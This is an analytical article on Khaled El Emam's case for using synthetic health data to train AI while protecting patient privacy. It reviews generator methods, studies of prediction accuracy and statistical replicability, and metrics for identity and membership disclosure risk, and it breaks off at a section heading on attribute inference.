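# Khaled El Emam on synthetic data as a privacy-preserving source of AI training data

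## El Emam's case for training AI on synthetic data

Synthetic data is data generated by a computer model that has learned the patterns in real data. In health research it often comes as a table in which each row describes a made-up patient, but the table keeps roughly the same averages, spreads and correlations as the real patient data. Khaled El Emam, who holds the Canada Research Chair in Medical AI at the University of Ottawa, has argued since at least early 2020 that such tables can give AI developers the data they need without exposing anyone's medical history.

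El Emam trained as an engineer and worked on software quality before moving into health research, where he found that privacy concerns kept useful data out of reach. He is a senior scientist at the research institute of the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario (CHEO) and directs its Electronic Health Information Laboratory. In March, Tollinsky (2026) reported in *University of Ottawa launches new applied AI centre for healthcare* that he also leads the university's new medical AI institute. He was scholar-in-residence at the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, the province's privacy regulator, from April 2024 to June 2025, according to its *IPC Scholar-In-Residence* page. His main job there was to update the regulator's guidelines on de-identification, which means removing or coarsening details in real records so that people are hard to recognise.

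He has also sold this kind of technology. He founded Privacy Analytics, a de-identification company that IMS Health bought in 2016, and stayed there until the end of 2019, according to *Khaled El Emam*, a profile by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. He then co-founded and ran Replica Analytics, which sold software for generating synthetic data, during part of the time he was recommending synthetic data to regulators and the public. The health analytics company Aetion (2022) bought Replica in January 2022, and El Emam stayed on. His present company, Woodway Assurance, sells software called EviData that checks whether de-identified or synthetic datasets are safe to share. A June release from Woodway Assurance (2026) named him as chief executive. This gives him a rather different interest, because a firm that sells privacy checks benefits when customers do not assume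 synthetic data is safe.

El Emam made his general argument in an undated essay and an undated podcast interview. The essay, *Accelerating AI with synthetic data*, must have appeared by February 2020, when the law firm Fox Rothschild quoted it on its blog. The essay's byline lists only his laboratory. The interview, *Real or fake*, is an episode of the Info Matters podcast from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario. The host introduces him as Replica's chief executive, but the episode's web page gives the title he held under Aetion, which suggests the interview was recorded around the time of Replica's sale to Aetion in January 2022.

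### How a generator makes new patients

On the podcast, El Emam explained the method using a database on maternal and infant health. Each row is a birth, and the columns record details such as whether the mother smoked, the baby's sex, the gestational age and the birth weight. A statistical or machine learning model, called the generator, trains on these real records, which are the source data. It learns the proportions within each column, such as the share of mothers who smoked, and the relationships between columns, such as how birth weight varies with smoking. It then generates new birth records that follow the same patterns.

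In mathematical terms the generator estimates a joint distribution, that is, how probable each combination of values is, and then samples from it. One way to do this is column by column:

$$P(\text{smoking, weeks, weight}) = P(\text{smoking}) \times P(\text{weeks} \mid \text{smoking}) \times P(\text{weight} \mid \text{smoking, weeks})$$

Suppose 12% of the mothers in the source data smoked. The generator makes each new mother a smoker with probability 0.12. If she is a smoker, it draws a gestational age, say 38 weeks, from the distribution it learned for smokers, and then a birth weight from the distribution for smokers who gave birth at 38 weeks. This produces one synthetic birth record, and the generator can repeat the procedure to create as many as needed.

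Generators built from sequential decision trees work in this way. Generative adversarial networks, which *A Gentle Introduction to Synthetic Data Generation* (El Emam, 2025) lists among the most used models, work differently. One network produces fake records, a second tries to tell them from real ones, and the first adjusts according to how well the second did. *Generating Benchmark Health Data Using a Tabular Diffusion Transformer* (Yan, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) surveys more recent work using diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into plausible records, and language models that treat each row as a sentence.

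El Emam describes the same feedback loop for every model. In a talk summarised in the Health Data Research Network's *The case for synthetic data*, he said that an evaluator compares the synthetic table with the real one, scores it for usefulness and privacy, and feeds the score back so that the generator can tune its settings. Tuning for usefulness alone, which he said is also possible, leaves the loop without any protection for privacy.

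Patient histories that span years are harder to synthesize than a table of births. Mosquera, El Emam and colleagues (2023), in *A method for generating synthetic longitudinal health data*, trained a generator on the records of 100,000 people in Alberta who had received morphine or oxycodone, with nearly ten million rows of drug data. Their method first generates a patient's age, sex and burden of other illness. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of earlier events, then generates the next event (such as a prescription, lab test or hospital stay), its details and the number of days since the last one. They cut histories off at 1,000 events, the 95th percentile, so they warn that the synthetic data may not suit studies of the heaviest users of health care.

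A generator can also overfit, learning particular source records instead of general patterns, and its output can then repeat real people's data. A decision tree, for example, sorts the source births into groups, such as smokers who gave birth before 30 weeks, and typically draws the next value from the values in the matching group. A draw from a group of forty mothers reveals little about any of them, but if the tree has kept splitting until the group holds one mother, the draw copies her value. If this happens in column after column, the synthetic record reproduces her real one.

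In his essay, El Emam warns of this and accepts that synthetic data can then still be personal information, meaning information about an identifiable person to which privacy law applies. On the podcast he was less careful, saying that no synthetic record could match a real one on every attribute. The method does not rule out such matches, and even without overfitting, a table with only a few coarse columns will contain many synthetic rows that match real ones by chance. He added that one can test for privacy risk and regenerate the table if the risk is high.

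Training AI on synthetic data involves two separate models. The generator trains on real records, so whoever builds it needs access to them. The downstream model, perhaps one that predicts low birth weight, trains later on the synthetic table, so its builders never need to see real patient records. Synthetic data therefore reduces the number of people who handle real records, but some people still have to. The downstream model also inherits the generator's errors, and researchers can only find out by experiment how much they reduce its accuracy.

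### The argument and its weak points

Put together from the essay, the podcast and the paper on Alberta, El Emam's argument runs roughly like this:

1. Building AI models takes large amounts of data.
2. People who need health data often cannot get it, in good part because of worries about privacy.
3. De-identification, the traditional remedy, has lost trust since researchers began to re-identify people in supposedly anonymous data, and it takes skills that are hard to find.
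4. Synthesis is largely automated, and its records do not map one-to-one to real people.
5. So synthetic data can supply AI builders while protecting the people in the source data.

Few people dispute the need for data, but it has two different causes. Some data exists but nobody will release it, and other data is scarce, as with rare diseases, for which El Emam also recommends synthetic "virtual patients". The argument above addresses the access problem much better than the scarcity problem. A generator can produce a million birth records from a thousand real ones, but apart from the assumptions built into the model, they contain no more information about births than the original thousand.

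Attempts to get access to data often fail. Mosquera and colleagues cite four studies in which researchers asked authors for individual-level data and succeeded 58%, 46%, 14% and 0% of the time. Most of these researchers wanted to pool or recheck clinical studies and were not AI developers, but there is no obvious reason a developer would fare better. *Data sharing statements*, a more recent study of journal policies, found much the same. Of 419 researchers who had stated that their data was available on request, 137 replied to an emailed request and 43, about one in ten, were able or willing to share.

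El Emam's argument depends on why requests for data fail, which is less clear. In that study, 75 researchers refused or set conditions, and 36 of them cited ethical or legal restrictions. Others cited intellectual property or a lack of time. Synthetic data might well help with the 36, but it doesn't help with the two thirds of researchers who never answered the email.

El Emam said on the podcast that privacy regulations are not really the obstacle, and that organisations read them too conservatively. If he is right, a new technique helps only to the extent that the cautious people accept it, and there is some evidence that they don't. In an interview with Anand in *How EviData Unlocks Safe Data Sharing*, after his time at the commissioner's office, El Emam said that approvals still stall for both de-identified and synthesized data because legal and privacy teams cannot easily verify that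 either is safe. He was promoting a product that addresses this problem, which is a reason to discount the remark somewhat. Still, it is hard to reconcile with his earlier hope that synthesis would gain the acceptance that de-identification had lost.

El Emam told the podcast that older de-identification methods had "historically worked quite well", but that attacks had turned the narrative against them. The attacks that Mosquera and colleagues cite include re-identifications of patients in hospital data from Washington State, Maine and Vermont. He gave a more substantial reason for using synthetic data in a 2021 talk, which Oxford Global's *Synthetic Data* reports. He said that each change to a real record makes the data less valuable, so organisations made fewer changes and relied more on security measures and contracts to control the remaining risk. Synthesis was supposed to solve this,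 but Alys Woodward, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, describes much the same trade-off for synthetic tables in *Safeguarding Privacy with Synthetic Data* (2024). A table too faithful to its source may expose people with distinctive records, while noise added to protect them makes the table less useful.

Automation and a good reputation are reasons to adopt a method, but they are not evidence that it protects anyone. By El Emam's account, the reputation of de-identification collapsed even though its methods had mostly worked. Synthetic data's good reputation could likewise mean only that fewer people have tried to attack it. Automation also creates a risk, because it lets someone with no training in privacy publish an overfitted table. Nor is it still much of an advantage over de-identification. The version of EviData that Woodway Assurance released in June 2026 uses AI agents to guide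 users through anonymizing real data, and the company advertises that they can do so without deep expertise.

The lack of a one-to-one link between synthetic rows and real people is the part of the argument that does bear on privacy. A de-identified row is an edited version of one person's row, so an attacker who matches it to a name has found that person. A synthetic row has no such original. The difference is real, but an attacker cares about what the rows reveal, not how they were made, and an overfitted generator can reveal a great deal without any formal link. El Emam conceded in the talk for the Health Data Research Network that generative models cannot guarantee low privacy risk, but said that one can measure the risk reasonably well.

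So the argument also depends on someone having measured the risk in the particular table and found it low. The essay recommends such a check, along with continued governance, since synthetic data keeps the biases of its source. But El Emam's 2025 slides, citing a review of medical studies, say that privacy "often isn't evaluated at all" and suggest that the lack of an agreed measure may be one reason. In *Synthetic data in medical research*, the outside researchers Kokosi and Harron (2022) called for more work on how to assess disclosure risk accurately and on how far formal analysis can rely on synthetic data.

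### What became of the adoption forecasts

El Emam also cited market forecasts, saying on the podcast that the research firms Gartner and Forrester expected most data for AI to be synthetic within a few years. In November 2021, his company's blog post *New Gartner survey suggests synthetic data is the future of data sharing* had given the figure as 60% of the data used to develop AI and analytics by 2024. In a December post, *Predictions and resolutions for synthetic data* (2021), the company called it exciting "to see these predictions materialize" and invited organisations to get in touch. Gartner's *Is Synthetic Data the Future of AI* (2022) estimated that synthetic data would completely overshadow real data in AI models by 2030.

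The enthusiasm had a basis in real use, since Public Health England had released synthetic cancer data and Statistics Canada had used synthetic data for hackathons. But in June 2024, the year for which the 60% had been forecast, Gartner was still discussing what hindered widespread adoption. A year later Gartner (2025) predicted that 60% of data and analytics leaders would face critical failures in managing synthetic data by 2027, a forecast that deserves no more trust than the earlier ones.

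The best available check on Gartner's forecast of 60% synthetic data by 2024 is Perforce's *The Synthetic Data Market Gap* (2026), a survey of 518 technology leaders from early 2026. It found that 51% of organisations were not using synthetic data in AI and machine learning work, 20% used it for specific purposes and 28% used it extensively. These figures are not directly comparable with Gartner's, because Perforce counted organisations and Gartner forecast a share of data. But if every organisation used the same amount of data, the synthetic share could not exceed about 48%, even if the organisations using synthetic data used no real data at all. A few very large users could push the share higher, but Gartner's 60% looks like a considerable overestimate.

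Perforce sells a synthetic data product and presents the shortfall as a gap in the market, which is a reason to read its explanations warily. Its respondents were interested in synthetic data, with 56% ranking it as the most suitable way to protect data in AI work. Their doubts were about its quality. Only 36% said it provides realistic data, and 13% of organisations had evaluated it for AI and found that it did not meet their needs.

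## Whether models trained on synthetic data work as well

Pilgram and El Emam (2025), in *Practical Applications of Synthetic Data Generation*, describe a direct way to check whether synthetic data is realistic enough for prediction, known as "train on synthetic, test on real". An evaluator sets aside some of the real records and trains the generator on the rest. The evaluator then trains a downstream model on the generator's synthetic table and uses it to make predictions for the real people whose records were set aside.

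The usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a model that predicts death, the AUROC is the probability that it predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients, so a model can have an excellent AUROC and still overstate everyone's risk.

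A low score can have more than one cause, so El Emam compares it with the score of a model trained on the real data. If only the synthetic data gives a low score, the generator has failed. If both scores are low, the source data is unsuitable for the task. Sometimes the synthetic data gives the higher score, which Pilgram and El Emam read as a possible sign that synthesis has made the data more diverse and helped the model perform better on new cases. I would be careful with that reading, because synthesis adds no new facts about patients. Any real gain has to come from smoothing out quirks in the source data, and a small gain may just be due to chance in which records were held back.

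This test requires access to the real records, so in practice only the organisation that holds them can run it. That organisation often doesn't know what users will want to predict, so it may have to use general measures of how closely the synthetic table resembles the real one.

### What the prediction studies found

El Emam's best-known example is a model of COVID-19 deaths. In *Evaluating the utility of synthetic COVID-19 case data* (2021), El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues used sequential decision trees to synthesize data from 90,514 Ontario cases, including 3,456 deaths. A mortality model scored an AUROC of 0.945 with the real data and 0.940 with the synthetic data. Because deaths were rare, they also reported a score that focuses on how well the model identifies the people who died. Guessing would score about 0.038 on this measure. The model scored 0.340 with the real data and 0.313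 with the synthetic data, a relative drop of 8%.

However, the model trained on synthetic patients was apparently also tested on synthetic patients, not real ones. The paper describes running the same analysis on each table, with each model tested on records left out of its own training sample. In that case, the 0.940 shows that deaths were about as predictable in the synthetic table as in the real one, which could be true even if the generator got some of the relationships wrong.

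Other results in the paper reduce that concern. In both models, the most important predictors were age, date, type of exposure and gender, in that order. The average predicted risk of death for people over 80 was 16.4% with real data and 17.7% with synthetic data. The model trained on synthetic data would probably have done well on real Ontarians. But this was an easy case, with only six columns to synthesize and one predictor, age, that mattered far more than the rest. El Emam and colleagues called for tests on more complex data. Replica Analytics partly funded the work, and El Emam and Mosquera both held equity in the company.

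Another group did test its models on real records. Its 2026 paper, *SynthCraft*, describes an AI assistant for generating synthetic data and uses the American health survey NHANES. A model trained on the real data scored 0.818, while models trained on the output of two generators scored 0.797 and 0.781. Two other generators did worse. The confidence intervals are wide enough that training on the output of the better two may have caused no loss, but the most likely loss is several times the 0.005 in the COVID-19 study.

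El Emam's laboratory has since run the test on a much larger scale to find out whether a hospital should synthesize its whole database once or make a new, smaller table for each request. The database may have hundreds of columns when a prediction model needs fifteen. In *Should we synthesize more than we need*, Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues (2025) chose a prediction task for each of 12 medical datasets and picked out the columns it required. They then added up to 120 other columns in various combinations, which gave 6,354 versions. They trained seven kinds of generator on 10,000 records from each version and used the downstream models to make predictions for 10,000 real people held back from training.

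For six of the seven generators, the extra columns made no significant difference to the main prediction model. With the seventh, a normalizing flow, the AUROC fell by 0.0004 per added column, or about 0.05 for 120 columns. Pilgram and colleagues call this effect very small, which is true per column, but a drop of 0.05 is ten times the gap in the COVID-19 study, and I doubt that a hospital choosing between two models would ignore it. With the other generators, synthesizing the whole table once looks sensible, at least for sources of about this size. Pilgram and colleagues did not vary the number of records, and they warn that smaller datasets may behave differently.

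### Why one synthetic table is not enough for statistics

Much health research estimates an effect, such as how much a treatment reduces relapses, rather than predicting individual outcomes. For this research, synthetic data needs to lead an analyst to the same conclusion as the real data. *Enabling COVID-19 Data Access Using Data Synthesis* (El Emam and Sood, 2021), an early attempt to test this, used 32,917 Ontario cases to compare odds ratios, which measure how much a factor multiplies the odds of death. The odds ratio for being male was 1.7 in the real data and 1.53 in the synthetic data. The corresponding odds ratios were 3 and 2.89 for age, and 0.9 and 0.93 for the date of the report.

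As El Emam and Sood say, the conclusions were the same. But all three synthetic estimates are closer to 1, which means no effect. We would expect this if the generator slightly weakened the relationships, but three estimates are too few to establish a pattern.

They also relied on a single synthetic table, which El Emam now advises against for this kind of analysis. An estimate from synthetic data is subject to chance twice, once in which real patients ended up in the source data and again in which synthetic patients the generator happened to draw. An ordinary analysis of one synthetic table ignores this and produces a confidence interval that is too narrow. El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data*, recommend generating several tables, averaging their estimates and calculating the variance as

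$$T = \bar{v}\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average variance from the separate analyses, $n$ is the number of real records, $k$ is the number of records in each synthetic table and $m$ is the number of tables. The first term covers chance in the source data, which no amount of synthesis can reduce. The second covers chance in the generator's draws, and it shrinks as the number of tables grows.

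If the synthetic tables are the same size as the source, $T$ is twice $\bar{v}$ with one table, so the correct interval is about 41% wider than the one from an ordinary analysis. With ten tables, it is only 5% wider. The error is much larger if someone generates a single table ten times the size of the source and analyzes the synthetic patients as if they were all real. By the same formula, the interval should then be 3.3 times as wide as the ordinary one.

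El Emam and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from each of three datasets (a colon cancer trial, a Canadian health survey and a Danish cancer registry) to find out how many synthetic tables are enough. They trained generators on every sample and generated up to 20 tables from each. With sequential trees, most of their measures stopped improving at around ten tables. El Emam therefore suggests that organisations release ten tables instead of one.

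The rule corrects for random error, but not for errors the generator makes every time. When a generative adversarial network produced the tables, the estimates stayed badly biased on two of the three datasets, however many tables were combined. The study tested only logistic regression, so it doesn't show that training a prediction model requires ten tables.

*Privacy-by-Design Approach to Generate Two Virtual Clinical Trials for Multiple Sclerosis*, a 2025 study, used a technique called "avatars" to make 1,080 synthetic versions of each of two trials. The main results held up in 72.5% of the synthetic versions of one trial and 80.8% of those of the other. Some of the failures probably reflect the different settings the researchers tried, not just chance, but an analyst who used a single synthetic version without checking it would have had a fair chance of getting a different result.

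El Emam's laboratory had combined ten tables in an earlier comparison of generators. In *Evaluating the Utility and Privacy of Synthetic Breast Cancer Clinical Trial Data* (2023), El Kababji, Mitsakakis and colleagues repeated the published analyses of eight breast cancer trials on synthetic data from three kinds of generator. The trials had between 48 and 7,576 patients each. One kind of generator, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress each record into a few numbers and rebuild it from them.

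| Generator | Estimate within the real confidence interval | Same direction and significance | Overlap of confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential trees | 8 of 8 trials | 7 of 7 | 0.77 to 0.99 |
| Adversarial network | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 0.50 to 0.88 |
| Variational autoencoder | 7 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 0.61 to 0.95 |

The totals differ because the adversarial network failed to train on one trial and significance did not apply to another. Sequential trees were clearly the most reliable, although they had the lowest overlap of the three methods on the 48-patient trial. El Kababji and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair. The open-source software they used for the other two methods handled missing values less well than their own software for the trees, and it allowed only limited tuning.

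Some outside evidence supports tree models. A team led by Eddy Saad of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center created synthetic versions of the records of 19,164 patients with metastatic breast cancer, according to The ASCO Post's *Advancing Clinical Trials and Decision Making With Synthetic Real World Data*. In an interview for VJOncology's *AI-generated synthetic cohorts for metastatic breast cancer research*, Saad said that tree models reproduced the real data most faithfully.

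### The limits El Emam states

Pilgram and El Emam write that the best generator varies from one dataset to the next, and results from other groups support this. CTGAN, the type of adversarial network that did badly in the 2024 study, was the best of the four generators in *SynthCraft*. Pilgram and El Emam add that how the real data is prepared matters a great deal, so two programs that implement the same kind of generator can give quite different results.

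Small source datasets are also a problem, because a generator trained on few records is more likely to overfit. There is no formula for the minimum size. In his talk slides, *Generating and Applying Synthetic Health Data*, El Emam puts it as low as 100 or 150 patients. Pilgram and El Emam say that having few columns reduces the risk of overfitting.

They also point out that overfitting can make synthetic data more useful while harming privacy. Good scores on the tests above are therefore no evidence that the data is safe to release. A generator that simply copied its source would pass the prediction test perfectly, because the downstream model would be training on the real records.

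El Emam also uses synthetic records to correct under-representation. In *An evaluation of synthetic data augmentation for mitigating covariate bias in health*, Juwara, El-Hussuna and El Emam (2024) deleted part of a minority group from a dataset and added synthetic members of that group to restore the balance. The resulting dataset still contains real records, so this method does not protect privacy.

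In one simulation, the true odds ratio was 1.25. Deleting half the group raised the estimate to 1.49. Adding synthetic records brought it back to 1.24, while duplicating the remaining real records only lowered it to 1.45. With 80% of the group deleted, adding synthetic records moved the estimate from 1.00 to 0.96, slightly further from the true value. But in another simulation with 80% deleted, where the deletions also depended on a second characteristic, the same correction moved the estimate from 1.09 to 1.24. El Emam therefore says the method helps when bias is low or medium (at most half the group is missing), but not consistently when it is high.

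Other groups have had both better and worse results. *Generative AI mitigates representation bias and improves model fairness through synthetic health*, a 2025 study of sepsis patients, removed 80% of the data from women and trained a generator on what was left. For women held back for testing, the average error in predicting heart rate was 12.1 with the depleted data, 6.6 with the synthetic data and 6.5 with the full real data. In *SynthCraft*, by contrast, adding synthetic records to the real ones did not improve predictions. The number of people left in the group may matter more than the share removed. Juwara and colleagues found their method least effective on their smallest dataset, which had 277 patients.

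### Whether good averages hide failures on rare groups

The headline results of El Emam's prediction studies are overall scores, which can be nearly equal even when one model does much worse for a small group of patients. If a group makes up 2% of patients and a model's accuracy for that group falls from 90% to 60%, the model's overall accuracy drops by only 0.6 percentage points. An overall AUROC can hide the same problem.

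Evidence from other researchers is especially useful here because much of the Canadian work comes from El Emam and his collaborators. *Synthetic health data in Canada* (Maleki Golandouz and Lix, 2026) found twelve studies that had synthesized Canadian health data, and El Emam is an author of seven.

Outside evidence suggests that synthetic data can serve some subgroups poorly even when it works well overall. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?*, a 2026 review, cites a benchmark by Warnecke and colleagues in which generators with similar overall usefulness had markedly different effects on subgroups. It also reports that carelessly adding synthetic records can worsen predictions for minorities while improving the overall figures. *Synthetic Data in Healthcare and Drug Development*, a 2025 review, warns that a generator may fail to reproduce less common kinds of patients even when the source data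 includes them.

In *SynthCraft*, the generators compared with real data in much the same way within age and ethnic groups as they did overall, which is somewhat reassuring. But the confidence intervals were about 0.1 wide for the whole sample and would normally be wider for subgroups, so the study could easily have missed a moderate failure in a subgroup.

Pilgram and colleagues acknowledge that synthesis could amplify biases in the source data. They say there are no established ways to check the fairness of synthetic data, which may be why researchers often don't check it, and they call for ethical oversight as well as measurement. The closest El Emam comes to a remedy is adding synthetic members of an underrepresented group, but his own results show that this is least dependable when most of the group is missing.

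As a precaution, whoever holds the real data can run the prediction test separately for each group that matters, but very rare groups may have too few real patients to test on. *An evidence informed framework for artificial intelligence in rare breast cancers*, a 2026 paper, treats synthetic data as a supplement for developing models and says that claims about the models' performance should be based on real patients.

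## How to test whether synthetic data reveals real people

El Emam claimed on a podcast that no synthetic record could match a real one on every attribute, which conflicts with his own warning about overfitting. Even if the claim were true, it would do little to show that synthetic data protects real people, because an attacker does not need to match every attribute. Someone who knows a neighbour's age, sex and postcode can look for a synthetic row with those three values and read the other values in that row.

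Quasi-identifiers are attributes that an outsider may already know about a person. Slides from El Emam's Electronic Health Information Laboratory treat sex and year of birth as quasi-identifiers and the code of a prescribed drug as the new information. An attacker who finds a row matching a neighbour's sex and year of birth learns something new only if the drug code in that row is also correct for the neighbour. El Emam has considerably changed how he measures this risk since 2020.

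### Matching a synthetic row to a person

Identity disclosure means correctly attaching a person's identity to a record. This is awkward to define for a synthetic row, which belongs to no real person. In *Evaluating Identity Disclosure Risk in Fully Synthetic Health Data*, El Emam, Mosquera and Bass (2020) therefore also required the attacker to learn something roughly true about the person.

El Emam and his co-authors illustrate this with an invented population that has only one North African and one European, both of whom are in the source data. The synthetic table also has one row for each. The North African earns $95,000 and the matching row lists $100,000, so an attacker would learn that person's approximate income. The European earns $70,000 but the matching row lists $110,000, so an attacker would infer the wrong income. They count only the first match as "meaningful identity disclosure."

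Their estimate starts from the chance of matching a randomly chosen person to a record, or a randomly chosen record to a person, whichever is higher. A match counts only if the attacker learns something new from at least 5% of the sensitive columns. They then lower the estimate because health records contain errors and because attackers in past attempts could verify only 23% of their suspected matches. They apply only half of this reduction to be cautious, which still lowers the estimated risk by roughly 40%.

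El Emam and colleagues used sequential decision trees to synthesize 64,490 hospital discharges from Washington State and 20,045 Canadian COVID-19 cases. The estimated risk was 0.0198 for the synthetic hospital data and 0.0086 for the synthetic COVID-19 data, compared with 0.098 and 0.034 for the real records. Their threshold was 0.09, which the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada have suggested for public releases of clinical trial data.

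The hospital result is fairly convincing. An earlier attack on real Washington records correctly identified 8 of 81 people (0.099), which is almost exactly the risk the method gives for the real data. Even without the 40% reduction, the synthetic hospital data would score only about 0.03. The COVID-19 result is less impressive because the real records were already well below the threshold.

### Working out who was in the source data

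An attacker may also do harm just by working out that someone's record was in the source data, which is called membership disclosure. For example, membership in a vaccine trial would suggest that a person supports vaccination. In *Validating a membership disclosure metric for synthetic health data*, El Emam, Mosquera and Fang (2022) wrote that they knew of no real attack of this kind on synthetic data, but argued that sharing synthetic data without showing that the risk is low would be hard to defend. Replica Analytics partly funded their work.

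To run the test, an evaluator trains the generator on some of the real records and holds back the rest. The evaluator then plays the attacker, with a list of target people from both groups, and calls a target a member if some synthetic record matches closely enough. Precision is the share of these calls that are right, and recall is the share of true members that the attacker finds. The F1 score combines them:

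$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An attacker can get a respectable score without looking at the synthetic data at all. If the source data covers a share $p$ of the population, an attacker who calls everyone a member has a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$, which gives

$$F_{\text{naive}} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The risk that the synthetic data adds is the attacker's improvement on this score, as a share of the largest improvement possible:

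$$F_{\text{rel}} = \frac{F - F_{\text{naive}}}{1 - F_{\text{naive}}}$$

Suppose the source data covers 10% of the population and the attacker scores 0.35. The naive score is 0.18, so $F_{\text{rel}}$ is about 0.21. If the source data instead covers half the population and the attacker scores 0.70, the naive score is 0.67 and $F_{\text{rel}}$ is only 0.10, even though the attacker's score is twice as high. El Emam and his co-authors set the highest acceptable value of $F_{\text{rel}}$ at 0.2 because earlier researchers had used that threshold. By that standard, the synthetic dataset in the first example narrowly fails and the one in the second passes.

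They also corrected a common mistake in earlier tests, which had usually made half the targets members. That gives the right answer only if the source data covers half the population. The share of members among the targets should be $p$, the share of the population that the source data covers.

Synthetic versions of seven cancer trials all passed, with scores from −1.42 to 0.052. Synthetic data from four larger datasets also passed. For the largest sample of Washington hospital records, synthesized with sequential trees, the published scores give an $F_{\text{rel}}$ of about 0.19, just below the cutoff, although hospital data from the same state had passed the identity test easily.

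The Ontario COVID-19 table was almost certain to pass the test. A target counted as a match if it differed from some synthetic record in no more than five columns. The table had only six, so one shared value was enough and practically everyone matched. With 15,000 source records, for instance, the attacker scored 0.283, exactly the naive score. The test would have given much the same result even if the generator had copied its source.

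### What the expert panel agreed on

By this time researchers had proposed so many privacy measures that evaluators had little basis for choosing among them. El Emam and Lisa Pilgram, a researcher at his institute, organised a panel of 13 specialists to narrow them down. The specialists rated 11 statements over three rounds, seeing an anonymous summary of everyone's ratings after each round, and reached agreement on ten (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025, *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*).

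A statement counted as agreed if its median rating was favourable and the ratings varied little, so it could pass with a couple of panellists against it. The organisers invited 20 people, many of them through one privacy journal and one conference, and chose only technical experts. They also prepared the analysis given to the panellists, who helped revise it. The result is therefore a good guide to what specialists in the field think, but not an independent check on El Emam's approach. Pilgram and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out group bias.

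The panel remained uncertain about only one statement, which proposed 0.2 as an anchor value for $F_{\text{rel}}$, the same figure El Emam had used as a cutoff in 2022. Some panellists thought any default would tempt people to ignore the sensitivity of the data, and others saw too little evidence for 0.2.

The most common privacy test measures how similar synthetic records are to real ones. The panel advised against reporting these similarity scores on their own. If hundreds of people share the same age group, sex and diagnosis, a synthetic row identical to one of their records exposes nobody. Even when a row matches a unique person on the quasi-identifiers, its sensitive values may be wrong. A good similarity score is also weak evidence of privacy. In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, Georgi Ganev and Emiliano De Cristofaro built an attack that recovered most of the unusual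 real records used to generate synthetic data that had passed such checks.

Distance can still be useful as part of a membership test. *Validated Synthetic Patient Generation for Small Longitudinal Cohorts* (2026) describes 40 trials in which researchers built a generator from the records of 15 of 23 patients and held back the other eight. The records used to build the generator were closer to the synthetic data (median distance 10.7) than those held back (15.4), so an attacker could use distance as a clue to membership. Distance measures and membership attacks can also disagree. In *Improving Clinical Validity in Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Using Best-of-N Sampling*, one generator's output clustered much more tightly around real records after the researchers changed how they selected it, but a membership attack still did no better than guessing. Either the clustering was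 harmless or the attack was too weak to exploit it.

**Differential privacy.** This technique adds randomness so that one person's record can change the output only by a limited amount. If $D$ and $D'$ are source datasets that differ in one record, and $M$ is the process that generates the synthetic data, then for any set of possible outputs $S$

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

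With an epsilon of 0.1, including a person's data can make an output at most 1.1 times as likely. The limit rises to 55 times with an epsilon of 4, and to about 22,000 times with 10. Yet Pilgram and colleagues found that some researchers considered 4 reasonable and others accepted anything below 10, while some companies and governments have gone above 18. The actual leak may be far smaller than these limits, but a large epsilon doesn't show whether it is. The panel therefore rejected epsilon as a measure of risk unless it is close to zero, and asked for the same tests on differentially private data as on any other synthetic data.

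*Comprehensive evaluation framework for synthetic tabular data in health* supports that advice with results on leukaemia records. Adding differential privacy cut one generator's measured membership risk from 0.306 to 0.065. An adversarial network's risk was only 0.0003 without differential privacy, so there was almost no risk to reduce.

Two of the 13 panellists were uncertain about the statement, mainly because they thought a small epsilon should be enough. A formal limit also has an advantage over the panel's tests, since it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The meaning of epsilon may become clearer, too, as a 2025 paper links differential privacy to the risks of re-identification, attribute inference and reconstruction. Jean Louis Raisaro, a co-author of the consensus study, discussed the paper with SYNTHIA, a European synthetic data project.

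**Quasi-identifiers.** An attack that matches records on some columns can succeed more often than one that uses them all, though many evaluators match on every column because they assume that an attacker who knows everything is the worst case. Pilgram and colleagues took ten health datasets, each with 50,000 records and 20 attributes. They trained a generator on 10,000 records from each and attacked its output with every possible combination of attributes, 1,048,575 per dataset. On average, attacks became less successful as they used more attributes. Even the best attack for each number of attributes stopped improving as the number grew, then did drastically worse with all 20.

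Matching on all attributes understated the risk because every extra column gives a synthetic record another chance to differ from the real one. A well-informed attacker therefore does better to ignore some of what they know. The panel recommends choosing the quasi-identifiers, trying every combination of them and using the highest score.

Two panellists reasonably disagreed. The same diagnosis column can include obesity, which neighbours may well know about, and interstitial nephropathy, a term even the patient may not recognise. Treating every column as a quasi-identifier would avoid having to judge what an outsider might know, but the number of combinations of columns doubles with each one added and passes a billion at 30.

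### A gap in the membership test

The consensus study also undercuts an example from El Emam's 2022 paper, in which he and his co-authors wrote that membership in a study of HIV patients would reveal that a person has HIV. Their test assumes that the attacker's targets come from the same population as the source data. If that population is people with HIV, the attacker already knows the diagnosis and can learn only that the person joined the study.

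Pilgram and colleagues simulated the difference with a source dataset of 1,000 young people with HIV in Ottawa. The city had 2,172 such people in the simulation, so an attacker who picked one at random would pick someone in the dataset 46% of the time. Among all 322,835 young people in the city, a random pick would be right only 0.3% of the time. The attack on the synthetic data was also much less precise in this larger group, but each correct claim there would reveal that the person has HIV. The researchers say that current measures give wrong estimates for attacks on the larger group, which are probably the ones patients would worry about most.

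El Emam advises releasing ten synthetic tables for statistical work, which also complicates testing. The panel wants evaluators to report the risk for individual tables and across several. But an attacker who has all ten can combine them, so the average of their separate risks may understate the overall risk.

### Inferring something sensitive

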